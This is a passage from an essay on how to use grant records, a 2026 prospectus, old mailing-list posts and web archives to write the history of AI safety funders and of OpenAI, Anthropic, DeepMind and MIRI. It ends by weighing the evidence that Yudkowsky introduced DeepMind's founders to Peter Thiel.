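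Grant databases appear sooner, but a funder can leave things out of its own database. The Donations List Website is useful because it lists many donors in one place and includes their stated reasons where available, but it isn't independent evidence of the grants. Naik also runs the site that hosts *Timeline of AI safety*, so when the two agree about a grant, both may have copied it from the funder.

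A researcher who combines databases can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, each have a page for the same $30 million grant to OpenAI.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

That grant, announced in March 2017, is much less well known than Musk's funding of OpenAI, but it was almost four-fifths as large as everything he gave. It made up about 23 per cent of the non-profit's donations, if OpenAI received all of it and reported its total donations correctly.

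Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for funding OpenAI at the time of the grant, which few donors do. It recommended $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, more analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

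The page says that the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, and only secondarily on what the money would buy. If AI transformed the world within twenty years, Open Philanthropy thought it "fairly likely" that OpenAI would be extraordinarily important, with far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risks. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to such a company and considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two best candidates.

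This was a good forecast, and Open Philanthropy published it in 2017, so nobody has to rely on Karnofsky's memory of making it. The page also shows that OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed something much bigger. This corrects the simpler story that a rich funder decided to buy its way into OpenAI.

The last part of the page discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder's good opinion of OpenAI was therefore not fully separate from OpenAI researchers' good opinion of their own laboratory, though a historian could easily count them as two independent judgements. Open Philanthropy said it had also consulted other safety organisations and AI laboratories.

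OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so despite its disclosures it isn't neutral, and it is a poor source for Open Philanthropy's private doubts. It does record one earlier disagreement. OpenAI at first stressed that AI should be distributed as widely as possible, and Open Philanthropy thought this might increase the risks. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but expected that there might be more.

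A founder's biography can mention this grant and still give the wrong impression of its size. *The Optimist*, or any other book about OpenAI's founders, should tell readers that Open Philanthropy's money was on the same scale as Musk's, that it came with a board seat, and that Karnofsky, the funder's director, was about to marry into the Amodei family. The board seat and the marriage help explain later events. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year his wife helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September and voted two years later to fire Altman.

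The grant page can't show that the grant led to the firing. OpenAI may have wanted Karnofsky on its board even without the money, and Toner might have become a director without him. Open Philanthropy foresaw this difficulty, and the first question it planned to ask in its reviews was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". A historian would learn more from its answer than from the size of the grant.

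### FTX's stake in Anthropic

Anthropic's early funding shows that the size of a payment can be a poor guide to the influence that comes with it. The company raised $124 million in 2021. In April 2022 it announced that it had raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

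Anthropic's announcement had named individuals as investors, including Bankman-Fried and two of his colleagues. The bankruptcy filings showed that the shares belonged to his failed group, which had bought them for $500 million through its trading firm, Alameda Research. Some customers told the court that their stolen deposits had paid for the stake. By early 2024 the stake was just under 8 per cent of Anthropic. The administrators sold it that year with the court's permission, first for about $884 million and then for $452 million. The largest buyer in the first sale was a company tied to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth.

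The $500 million was 71 per cent of the money Anthropic had announced in its first two rounds. A profile of Dario Amodei can present the investment as an awkward episode about a disgraced investor. Amodei told Big Technology that he had seen enough warning signs to sell Bankman-Fried only non-voting shares and keep him off the board. If that is right, Bankman-Fried got less formal say over Anthropic for $500 million than Karnofsky got over OpenAI through a $30 million grant.

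The money may still have mattered a great deal. Anthropic received it seven months before the release of ChatGPT, when few investors would have put that much into a company with no product. Another investor might have put in as much within a year, since investors became much keener on AI in 2023. The court had to establish who owned the shares and what they would sell for, and had no reason to ask what Anthropic would have done without the money.

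### Anthropic's prospectus

For its first five years Anthropic chose what to reveal about its ownership. That began to change when it decided to sell shares to the public. In June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it filed the public version on 26 October, according to Anthropic (2026). SEC staff had nearly five months to review the draft, and National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that in such reviews they may ask a company to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks. Even so, a table of what Anthropic owed under its contracts was still blank in October. An amendment on 2 November filled it in with a total of $895.4 billion.

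The most useful correction concerns the founders. Profiles of Amodei naturally put him at the centre, but the filing shows that the seven co-founders have nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). The table's figures for holdings before the sale come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Co-founder | Shares (millions) |
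|---|---|
| Tom Brown | 244.2 |
| Sam McCandlish | 243.4 |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 |
| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 |

Dario Amodei has 14.2 per cent of the founders' shares, slightly less than an equal seventh. He ranks last in this table, but would rank first if it included another 4.6 million shares that donor-advised funds own and he has the right to vote. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* said that five of the others held more shares than he did, but left out McCandlish. The figure for Amodei's sister includes options and stock units held by her husband, Karnofsky, who also appears on the 2017 grant page.

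The seven co-founders also share control equally. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own will cast 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Financial Express reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how that company votes. A separate trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

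The equal split is hard to reconcile with the idea that six people simply followed Amodei out of OpenAI, but it doesn't show that the seven contributed equally. They may have chosen it to avoid quarrels, and a chief executive makes many decisions that never reach a vote. Still, the filing gives an author a reason to ask what Brown or McCandlish did, which a profile of Amodei might not.

The filing is less helpful about investors. Amazon was expected to own about 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after the share sale, and Google's parent, Alphabet, about 13.7 per cent. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that they are the only large outside shareholders named in the filing, because investors who own less than 5 per cent and aren't selling can stay unnamed. The exhibits add some of the conditions on the big companies' funding. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn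 chip notes* (2026) reported that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

Amazon and Google invested after the first two rounds. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded AI safety work for many years, led Anthropic's first round in 2021, and Moskovitz also took part. Tallinn and Moskovitz matter more than Amazon to a history of how the safety community helped create the company, yet a list of its large shareholders in 2026 omits them. The list also omits FTX, whose administrators sold the last of its Anthropic shares in 2024. Mowshowitz puts the total that Anthropic has raised at $141 billion. FTX's half a billion is about a third of one per cent of that, but it was most of the money the company had in 2022.

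Companies have stronger legal reasons to get the facts right in a prospectus than on a podcast. Under American law, investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares may also have to pay unless they can show that they checked the facts properly, and a deliberate falsehood can be a crime.

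The law has much less effect on emphasis. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, and in its own, Anthropic calls its structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Mowshowitz, who has long worried that AI could kill everyone, thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A less worried reader might find the same pages alarming enough. Either way, the document is much better evidence of who controls Anthropic than of what its founders believe.

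### What the money leaves out

A payment shows that somebody supported a project at a certain time. That is often enough to correct a memoir, since we can check whether a person who claims to have backed a cause from the beginning was paying for it then. But a payment can't show that the money changed anything, and much work on AI safety never involved a grant.

Grant records leave out help that involved no money. No donations list would include Yudkowsky's introduction of DeepMind's founders to Thiel, though it may have mattered more than many grants that do appear. Grant records can also miss anonymous gifts. In 2021 MIRI announced the largest donation in its history, about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, from a supporter it didn't name. The donation was roughly twice the largest grant Open Philanthropy had ever made to MIRI, but a historian who ranked MIRI's supporters from grant databases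 alone would miss it.

The largest gap in these records is probably research that companies fund themselves. Google paid the salaries of Legg's safety team at DeepMind for its part of the 2017 work on human preferences. DeepMind has filed annual accounts in Britain, but these show its total spending on staff without separating out safety. A grant database can therefore list a small institute's $200,000 grant, with the funder's reasons, but have no entry for dozens of salaried researchers.

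A history written from such databases would give too much credit to funders. Each entry records a donor's decision and names the people who did the work only as recipients, if at all. A founder's biography has the opposite bias and tends to treat money as something the founder obtains. Reading both helps, but the biases don't cancel out. Akrour, who trained agents from people's preferences before OpenAI and DeepMind did, is likely to be missing from both.

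The founders of Anthropic may soon make the records harder to interpret. Lichtenberg reported that they have promised to give away most of their wealth, which could make them some of the largest donors in the field. The 4.6 million shares that Amodei votes on behalf of donor-advised funds were worth about $340 million at the middle of the offer's price range. He presumably gave the funds those shares. When the funds pass the money on, they will list the recipients on their tax returns but needn't disclose whose advice they followed.

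## What dated posts and web archives can correct

Grant records show what people funded but rarely what they believed. The early AI safety community argued about its beliefs in public, and much of that argument survives in dated messages. A post from 2003 has no hindsight bias about later events if nobody has edited it since.

### Where the posts are

The oldest discussions took place on mailing lists. The Extropians list was for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was more specialised and covered superhuman AI and threats to humanity. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates SL4's first message to 6 February 2000, almost six months before the Singularity Institute existed.

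From 2009 much of the discussion moved to LessWrong. The comments there can be as useful as the posts, because authors can edit a post years later but a comment may still quote the words they removed.

The Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive, holds dated copies of web pages. Its first copy of the Singularity Institute's website is from 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding.

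In December 2016 a donor writing as Larks posted a review of the year's research on AI risk and compared organisations that might deserve a donation. Larks did this every year until 2021. The reviews record what one careful reader thought of papers within months of their publication, before it was clear which would matter. They also cover work that later histories left out.

The Timelines Wiki, a collection of chronologies written largely by contributors whom Vipul Naik paid, includes *Timeline of AI safety* and the timeline of MIRI. It is useful for finding the original posts but doesn't replace them.

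### Checking a post

Readers can sometimes date an undated page from a dated report of the same news. *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, has no date. But Yudkowsky (2001) told the Extropians list the same news on 8 April in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, so the notice is almost certainly from about then.

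Edits are harder to spot. Yudkowsky published a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, on 1 January 2000. According to the timeline of MIRI, he declared large parts of it obsolete that September. One surviving copy has a last-modified date of 25 April 2001, so it may include later edits. An earlier copy would be better evidence of his view when he published it.

Archives of old emails can contain later changes too. In May 2004 the Singularity Institute's executive director sent the institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004), *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, to the SL4 mailing list. In the list's online archive, the institute's links all use MIRI's current web address, but a subscriber's own copy of a 2003 message has the older one. The archive's software rebuilt the bulletin's page in July 2013, the year the institute became MIRI, and somebody had probably replaced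 the addresses by then. The change is harmless, but the archived text isn't exactly what subscribers received.

A reissued document can also mislead readers about where people were. The suggested citation in the current edition of Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, places the institute in San Francisco in June 2001. According to MIRI's timeline, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area only in February 2005, and the 2004 bulletin still gave a phone number with an Atlanta area code. A historian who trusted the citation would put the institute among Silicon Valley's technologists and investors nearly four years too early.

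Reading the surrounding thread can change who deserves credit. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) was answering Bill Hibbard, who had published a book on superintelligent machines the year before and thought the institute was neglecting politics. Yudkowsky wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the problem is people doing it by accident", a line that makes him look far-sighted when quoted alone. Hibbard predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, which would give the AIs values that served profit or military power. He wanted a public movement and a government agency to regulate them.

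Yudkowsky replied that there was "nothing to fight over", because anyone who knew how to give an AI a set of values could give it fair ones. He listed six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's proposals, including that AI would improve gradually and at roughly the same rate for everyone, and rejected all six. Hibbard's message now looks better on the question of who would own the biggest systems. But Yudkowsky warned that people who didn't understand what they were doing might "brute-force AI" with enough computing power, and many safety researchers would say this has happened. Selective quotation can make either man seem to have predicted the future, so a fair comparison needs both messages in full.

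Hibbard kept a page called *SIAI critique*, where he linked to the debate and accused the institute of "contempt for the democratic process". He was not neutral, but his page leads to replies that a search for Yudkowsky's name might miss.

Knowing who the original readers were also helps. SL4's subscribers already took superhuman AI seriously, so Yudkowsky didn't have to argue that it was possible. Emerson's bulletin was partly an appeal for money to people excited about the singularity, which it defined as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. But the institute's tax returns, written for officials with no such enthusiasm, gave much the same aim, so the aim probably wasn't just a pitch to donors.

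### What the Singularity Institute set out to do

Posts from the Singularity Institute's first five years describe a more ambitious purpose than later accounts of its founding do. In a common account, the founders set out in 2000 to protect people from dangerous AI. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article from April 2011, gave the founding purpose as developing safe AI software.

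In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky worried about human extinction, but he thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause and AI the remedy. He wanted to build a "seed AI" before anyone developed dangerous nanotechnology. This program would be less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, his announcement of the plan to other enthusiasts, gave a target date of 2010. The institute did not exist yet, so this is evidence of one founder's thinking rather than its official policy. But the official notice of April 2001 gave the institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI to surpass people.

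The founders weren't simply reckless. In October 2000, three months after the founding, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: 'friendly AI' research* that he had been discussing Friendly AI with Ben Goertzel, who was developing a system called Webmind. Goertzel expected AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within a human economy, and Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him to at least design for a much faster rise. In June 2001, Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long analysis of how to build a benevolent machine.

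MIRI itself now says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to its official history, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that giving such AI humane values would be a problem, and the institute then turned most of its research to that problem. This account is more believable than Wikipedia's because it is less flattering, and the early posts are broadly consistent with it.

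These sources don't show a complete change of position, however. A year after Yudkowsky told Hibbard that accidental destruction was the danger, Emerson's bulletin still described a project to produce "the world's first artificial general intelligence" and argued that anyone who wanted to accelerate the singularity should accelerate AI. The main difference from 2001 was that the institute now would not start a project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone.

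The project had two confirmed team members, one of them Yudkowsky, and the institute was looking for major donors to match $10,000 in gifts towards his subsistence salary. In March and April 2004 the institute listed $8,600 in one-time donations and $280 a month from regular donors.

*Singularity Summit* (June 2010), a post by the outside charity evaluator GiveWell, described the institute's mission quite differently, as lowering the risks of creating AI that far exceeds human abilities. The writer knew about the subject only from two blogs and a conversation with the institute's president, Michael Vassar, so the description probably reflects how the institute's own circle explained its work at the time.

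The aim therefore changed in stages. Yudkowsky was working on how to make AI benevolent within months of the founding, and by May 2003 he treated an AI built by mistake as the central threat. The plan to build the first AGI lasted at least another year, and the wording on the tax returns didn't change until 2007. In one sentence, an author could write that the founders set out to build superhuman AI, came to see that it might kill everyone, and for some years still hoped to build a safe version first.

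Even a careful chronology can make MIRI's early work sound more like its later work. The timeline of MIRI describes Flare, a programming language the institute launched in July 2001, as intended for AI development and safety, and as a sign of early commitment to safer AI. But according to Wikipedia's text from 2011, Flare's designers had the challenges of seed AI in mind, and the institute dropped the language to concentrate on Friendly AI. If so, Flare was part of the effort to build AI, and the safety research replaced it. The timeline's explanation therefore looks like hindsight, though its date is still useful.

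### Shane Legg's forecasts

Legg is unusual among the founders of AI companies because he posted numerical forecasts on his blog before he had a company to promote. In December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, he wrote that for about ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He added that sceptics would deny it when it happened, then tried to make his forecast more precise.

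| Date | Where | Forecast of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | His blog | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90 per cent range from 2018 to 2036 |
| June 2011 | Written interview on LessWrong | 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028, 90 per cent by 2050 |
| December 2011 | His blog | "Unchanged": most likely year 2025, average 2028 |
| October 2023 | Patel's podcast | 50 per cent by 2028 |

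People now usually say that Legg has for more than a decade put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent. The 2011 interview supports this exactly. His blog posts come close, but they differ in ways that affect how we judge the forecast.

In the second blog post he specified a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its average is later than its median, the date by which the chance reaches 50 per cent. If all three are measured in years from the forecast,

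$$\text{median} = \left(\text{mean}^2 \times \text{mode}\right)^{1/3}$$

where the mode is the most likely date. Counting from the start of 2012, the mean is 16 years and the mode 13, so the median is about 14.9 years, or roughly 2027. The same curve gives about a 57 per cent chance by 2028 and 99 per cent by 2050. Six months earlier he had given only 90 per cent by 2050. His central estimate barely moved, but he was less consistent about how late AGI might arrive. He may just have answered the interviewer in round numbers.

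Legg also told Patel that he had formed this belief around 2001, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In 2009 he recalled that he had held it for ten years and that his predicted date had been 2025. The difference is small, but while his posts show what he thought in 2009, his account of the previous decade already depended on memory. Kurzweil's influence matters more, because he had predicted human-level machines by around 2029, so the two forecasts are not independent.

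Retellings often leave out another prediction Legg made in December 2011. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. No single system clearly fitted that description by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound. Legg was a few years too early but roughly right about the direction of research.

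Whether the main forecast succeeds depends on what counts as AGI. Roose told CBS News that existing systems already meet his definition, which requires them to be at least as intelligent, honest and reliable as a random stranger. He acknowledged that other people demand much more. Someone grading Legg in 2028 should use the definition he had in mind when he made the forecast, but the short blog posts leave a lot of room for argument about what that was.

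Selection is also a problem. Readers hear about Legg's forecast of 2025 because he founded an important laboratory and because the date now seems plausible. Few people quote Yudkowsky's target of 2010, which is as easy to find, though it was more a goal than a forecast and he soon declared much of the plan obsolete. To judge whether Legg had unusual foresight, we would need the forecasts of everyone who posted one in those years, including people whose blogs nobody reads any more.

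The posts are evidence about the motives of one DeepMind founder. Before the company existed, he expected human-level AI within about twenty years, and in the 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century. That counts against any suggestion that he adopted these views to attract investors or to look responsible after ChatGPT. The posts can't show how much he influenced Hassabis or Suleyman, who left no comparable record.

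### What the archives miss

People who write in public leave far more evidence than people who manage, build or regulate things, so archives overrepresent writers, much as grant databases overrepresent funders. Emerson's bulletin thanked a volunteer, Christian Rovner, for making progress every week for eight weeks. A historian will find little else about Rovner beyond a line or two like that, but could spend months reading Yudkowsky. An engineer at DeepMind or an official preparing a meeting with Anthropic usually can't post about the work.

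An organization may also publish less by choice. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default, partly because it feared that others might misuse the results. Someone counting its papers and posts could mistake that decision for a decline in work.

Some posts disappear because their owners replace them. When the Singularity Institute rebuilt its website in October 2002, it took down an introduction to the singularity that Yudkowsky (2002) described as "now-outdated" in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*. The Wayback Machine may have a copy, but only if its software visited while the page was online, and site owners can ask the Internet Archive to remove pages. In 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post about a future AI that might punish people who hadn't helped to create it, but readers had kept copies, and the post is now among the best known in the site's history.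 Nobody is likely to have saved an obscure post that its author quietly removed.

Compilers also leave things out, so readers should check their rules before treating an absence as evidence. *Inclusion criteria for full timeline in timelines*, the Timelines Wiki's general guide, recommends no more than 300 to 500 rows and leaves out minor staff changes. It aims to include events an organisation would never mention in its own history, such as the start of a mailing list, and draws more on blogs than official histories do. These choices are sensible, but they give further weight to people who wrote online.

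The guide also advises compilers to prefer events that several sources identify. This helps to exclude random anecdotes, but it would admit a story that three books took from the same informant and might exclude an event that only one engineer saw.

A rule about format can have a larger effect on what a timeline leaves out. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* covers seven venues since 1994, but for mailing lists it mainly includes threads that Dai started, so the compiler admits that it will probably miss substantive posts in other people's threads. A timeline of Yudkowsky's publications that followed the same rule would leave out his answer to Hibbard. *Timeline of AI safety* aims to be comprehensive about important speculation before 2000 but is more selective afterwards, so a person's absence from its entries for 2005 is weak evidence that they didn't matter.

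Disappearing messages, one of Roose's reasons for writing his book, are a bigger problem because no change in the rules will bring them back. OpenAI's founders argued about control by email in 2017, and a lawsuit made those emails public, but it couldn't have recovered a Signal chat deleted from every participant's phone unless someone had taken a screenshot.

Historians may be able to reconstruct an argument among a few dozen enthusiasts in 2003 better than a decision made twenty years later at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. For some recent events, interviews with participants will be the only evidence left. Roose compared the prospect to having no contemporaneous records of the Apollo programme. His own notes could become the best surviving record of some decisions, but he promised his sources anonymity by default, so historians may never be able to check those notes.

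## Weighing one claim across all the sources

Eliezer Yudkowsky is often said to have helped DeepMind get its first funding by introducing its founders to the investor Peter Thiel. The claim appears in books, interviews and social media posts, and readers can compare it with a conference programme and company filings. If it is true, a man who thinks AI will probably kill everyone helped to start one of the leading AI companies.

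Thiel co-founded PayPal and later the venture capital firm Founders Fund. He gave money to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute and helped pay for its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. *Timeline of AI safety* names him and Jaan Tallinn as the key funders of the field before 2013.

### Who says what

Altman wrote on X in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "helped deepmind get funded" at a time when few people took AGI seriously. He didn't mention Thiel or an introduction. In 2010 he was running Loopt, and nothing suggests he was there. The post was also partly a tease, since Altman was arguing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the technology he feared.

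Cade Metz had given a more specific version two years earlier. He wrote in the New York Times in February 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel at Thiel's San Francisco house in 2010. In *Genius Makers*, published the next month, Metz added that Legg and Hassabis had arranged to speak at the 2010 summit because they knew Thiel would invite the speakers to a party. Metz quotes Legg on why they wanted Thiel's money, so Legg probably supplied some of the story.

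In Mallaby's version, as summarised in Millicosm's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Mallaby relied at least partly on Legg's memory of what Yudkowsky said. He also wrote that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" (quoted in the LessWrong review), which makes it more plausible that Hassabis needed an introduction.

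Yet in a podcast interview, Ferriss' *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby described the investment without mentioning Yudkowsky. He said that Hassabis came to the West Coast looking for capital and that Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, fell in love with him and his idea. Mallaby presumably hadn't changed his mind about the introduction. He was answering a question about Nosek, and the story makes sense without it.

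Hassabis usually tells a story about chess to explain how he got Thiel's money. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) repeats the version he gave the New York Times that December. He had prepared "for a year" to meet Thiel, who loves chess. At the party he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which players generally count as equal in value, and Thiel agreed to see him and his co-founders the next day. DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, the page for an episode of the company's podcast, also says that chess helped him get the money. Both accounts depend on Hassabis, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

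Thiel told Mallaby that he invested because he thought founders with a mission tend to have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was the one that would build AGI. That doesn't help to establish who introduced them. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* reports that Thiel has since used Yudkowsky in lectures as an example of the sort of person who might be the Antichrist. Confirmation from Thiel that Yudkowsky made the introduction would therefore be especially valuable, because he would have little wish to credit Yudkowsky with one of his best-known investments.

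LessWrong members sometimes mention that Yudkowsky has admitted helping DeepMind get started and regrets it, but they tend to paraphrase him. His own words, with a date and some detail, would be much better evidence.

The programme for the 2010 summit, held in San Francisco on 14 and 15 August, lists Hassabis, Legg and Yudkowsky as speakers. Britain's company register shows that DeepMind became a company on 23 September, less than six weeks later. DeepMind's filings can't show who introduced whom at a party, but they should settle how much Founders Fund paid, because British companies have to report the shares they issue. Mallaby told Ferriss that the fund paid $2 million for half of DeepMind, while the New York Times reported about $2.25 million.

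| Source | Date | Account of the first funding | Whose testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit programme | August 2010 | Hassabis, Legg and Yudkowsky all spoke | The organisers, at the time |
| Hassabis, in a talk | 2017 | Thiel decided to invest in the first meeting | Hassabis |
| Metz | 2021 | Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel at Thiel's house | Probably Legg, perhaps others |
| Altman | February 2023 | Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funded | Unknown |
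| New York Times, in Business Insider | December 2023 | Hassabis won Thiel's attention with chess | Hassabis |
| Mallaby's book | 2026 | Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced both to Thiel | Legg, at least in part |
| Mallaby, to Ferriss | 2026 | Nosek persuaded Founders Fund to invest | Mallaby's interviews, including one with Thiel |

Reference sites add more versions of the story without adding witnesses. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists Hassabis as having met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference. The wording appears to come from a who's who that the New York Times published with its December 2023 article. This is a weaker claim than that Yudkowsky introduced them, because he could have hosted the conference without doing so.

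Another LittleSis page lists Thiel, Tallinn, Musk, Scott Banister and the firm Horizons Ventures as owners of DeepMind but gives no dates, so a reader could easily assume that they all paid for its launch. In the forum exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn corrected this impression, writing that his fund had joined only in the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent.

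### Three claims in one

The usual version combines three claims, and a source can support one without supporting the others:

- Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel.
- The introduction led to the investment.
- Without the introduction, DeepMind would have found no money, or found it later.

Metz and Mallaby both support the claim that the introduction happened. It is plausible, since the programme lists three of the four men at the same conference. Metz sets the introduction at Thiel's house, while Millicosm's summary of Mallaby seems to set it at the summit. The party at Thiel's house was for the summit's speakers, so the difference may only be loose wording. A bigger problem is that "introduction" could mean an email Yudkowsky sent beforehand, a serious recommendation, or a few words across a crowded room, so witnesses could all remember an introduction and mean different things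 by it.

Whether the introduction led to the investment depends on what persuaded Founders Fund. Mallaby gives most of the credit to Nosek. Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and he and the other partners were put off by Hassabis's plan to stay in London. Nosek insisted on the deal and offered to fly over for board meetings. One enthusiast could make a great difference there, because Thiel disliked choosing investments by vote and let partners back companies they felt strongly about.

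Hassabis told an audience in 2017 that Thiel decided at their first meeting to invest. That is hard to reconcile with Nosek's struggle, and Hassabis went on to say that "eventually we convinced him" about London. Perhaps Thiel liked the idea at once and the argument about London came afterwards. In either version, Thiel was persuaded mostly by what happened after the introduction.

Yudkowsky may still have influenced the decision if Thiel trusted his judgement. Thiel had funded his work for years and had few other people to ask whether a plan to build AGI was serious. A warm recommendation from Yudkowsky would then have mattered much more than a handshake. Only Thiel or a message from the time could show whether Yudkowsky gave one.

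### Counting informants instead of accounts

Metz, Mallaby and Altman all credit Yudkowsky, but they count as three separate confirmations of the story only if they are independent. A short calculation, using illustrative probabilities, shows how much difference independence makes.

Suppose the reader starts at even odds, or 1 to 1, that Yudkowsky made the introduction. Each piece of evidence then changes the odds according to how much more likely it would be if the claim were true:

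$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

Suppose an account of the introduction would appear in print with probability 0.8 if the introduction happened and 0.5 if it didn't. The second number is high because people like to repeat a neat story. Each account therefore multiplies the odds that the introduction happened by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6.

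| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent accounts | 1.6 × 1.6 × 1.6 | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |
| Three accounts that repeat one informant | 1.6 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| One informant and a dated record | 1.6 × 6 | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |

The repetitions in the second row add no evidence. If Legg told Metz about the introduction, we would expect him to tell Mallaby the same thing whether or not he remembered it correctly, so his second telling multiplies the odds by about 1.

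The dated record in the last row might be an email from August 2010 in which Yudkowsky put the founders in touch with Thiel. The probability of finding such an email might be only 0.6 if he made the introduction, since he could have done it in person or lost the email. It might still be 0.1 if he didn't, since an email that seemed to show the introduction could be about something else. Dividing 0.6 by 0.1 gives 6, so this email would be stronger evidence than three independent accounts.

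The summit programme is also a dated record, but it is much weaker evidence. All three men would probably have spoken at the summit even if Yudkowsky had never introduced anybody to Thiel. If the probability that all three spoke were 0.9 with an introduction and 0.8 without one, the programme would multiply the odds that he made an introduction by only about 1.1.

Real accounts are often only partly independent of each other. Mallaby interviewed Thiel as well as Legg, so he could have caught a mistake that Metz had missed. Altman could have heard the story from Thiel, whom he knew well, or read it in the New York Times. If the first account multiplied the odds by 1.6 and the other two by 1.2 each, even odds would become 2.3 to 1, or 70 per cent.

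Omissions are also evidence, though usually weaker. Suppose Hassabis would leave Yudkowsky out of the chess story with probability 0.7 if the introduction happened and 0.9 if it didn't. His silence then multiplies the odds that it happened by about 0.8. A reader should apply this factor only once, however many journalists have printed the chess story, because they all heard it from him.

All these probabilities are guesses, and a reader could get almost any answer by choosing others. That is a good reason not to believe the figure of 80 per cent, but a weaker objection to the comparison between the rows. A reader who trusts journalists more might use 0.9 and 0.3, which gives 96 per cent for three independent accounts and 75 per cent for one informant. A sceptic who used 0.6 and 0.5 would get 63 and 55 per cent. Either reader would make the same error by counting Legg three times, because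 that cubes a number they should have used once. The calculation makes the double counting visible, and it requires the reader to ask where each account came from.

The introduction probably happened. Legg was one of the people introduced, he had no obvious reason to give Yudkowsky undeserved credit, and neither Thiel nor Hassabis seems to have denied it.

### DeepMind without the introduction

Even if we were certain about the introduction, the third claim would still be open. Every account in the table describes what happened in 2010, as would an email from Yudkowsky to Thiel. This evidence would look the same whether or not Hassabis and Legg would have met Thiel without the introduction.

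There are good reasons to think Hassabis and Legg would have met Thiel. Hassabis says he had been preparing for a year, and if Metz is right, he and Legg chose the summit because it would get them into Thiel's house. Once inside, Hassabis could have walked up to the chessboard without help, or Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, might have introduced them. Hassabis's claim that he prepared for a year makes him look shrewd, so it deserves some caution, but Metz's account of the plan supports it.

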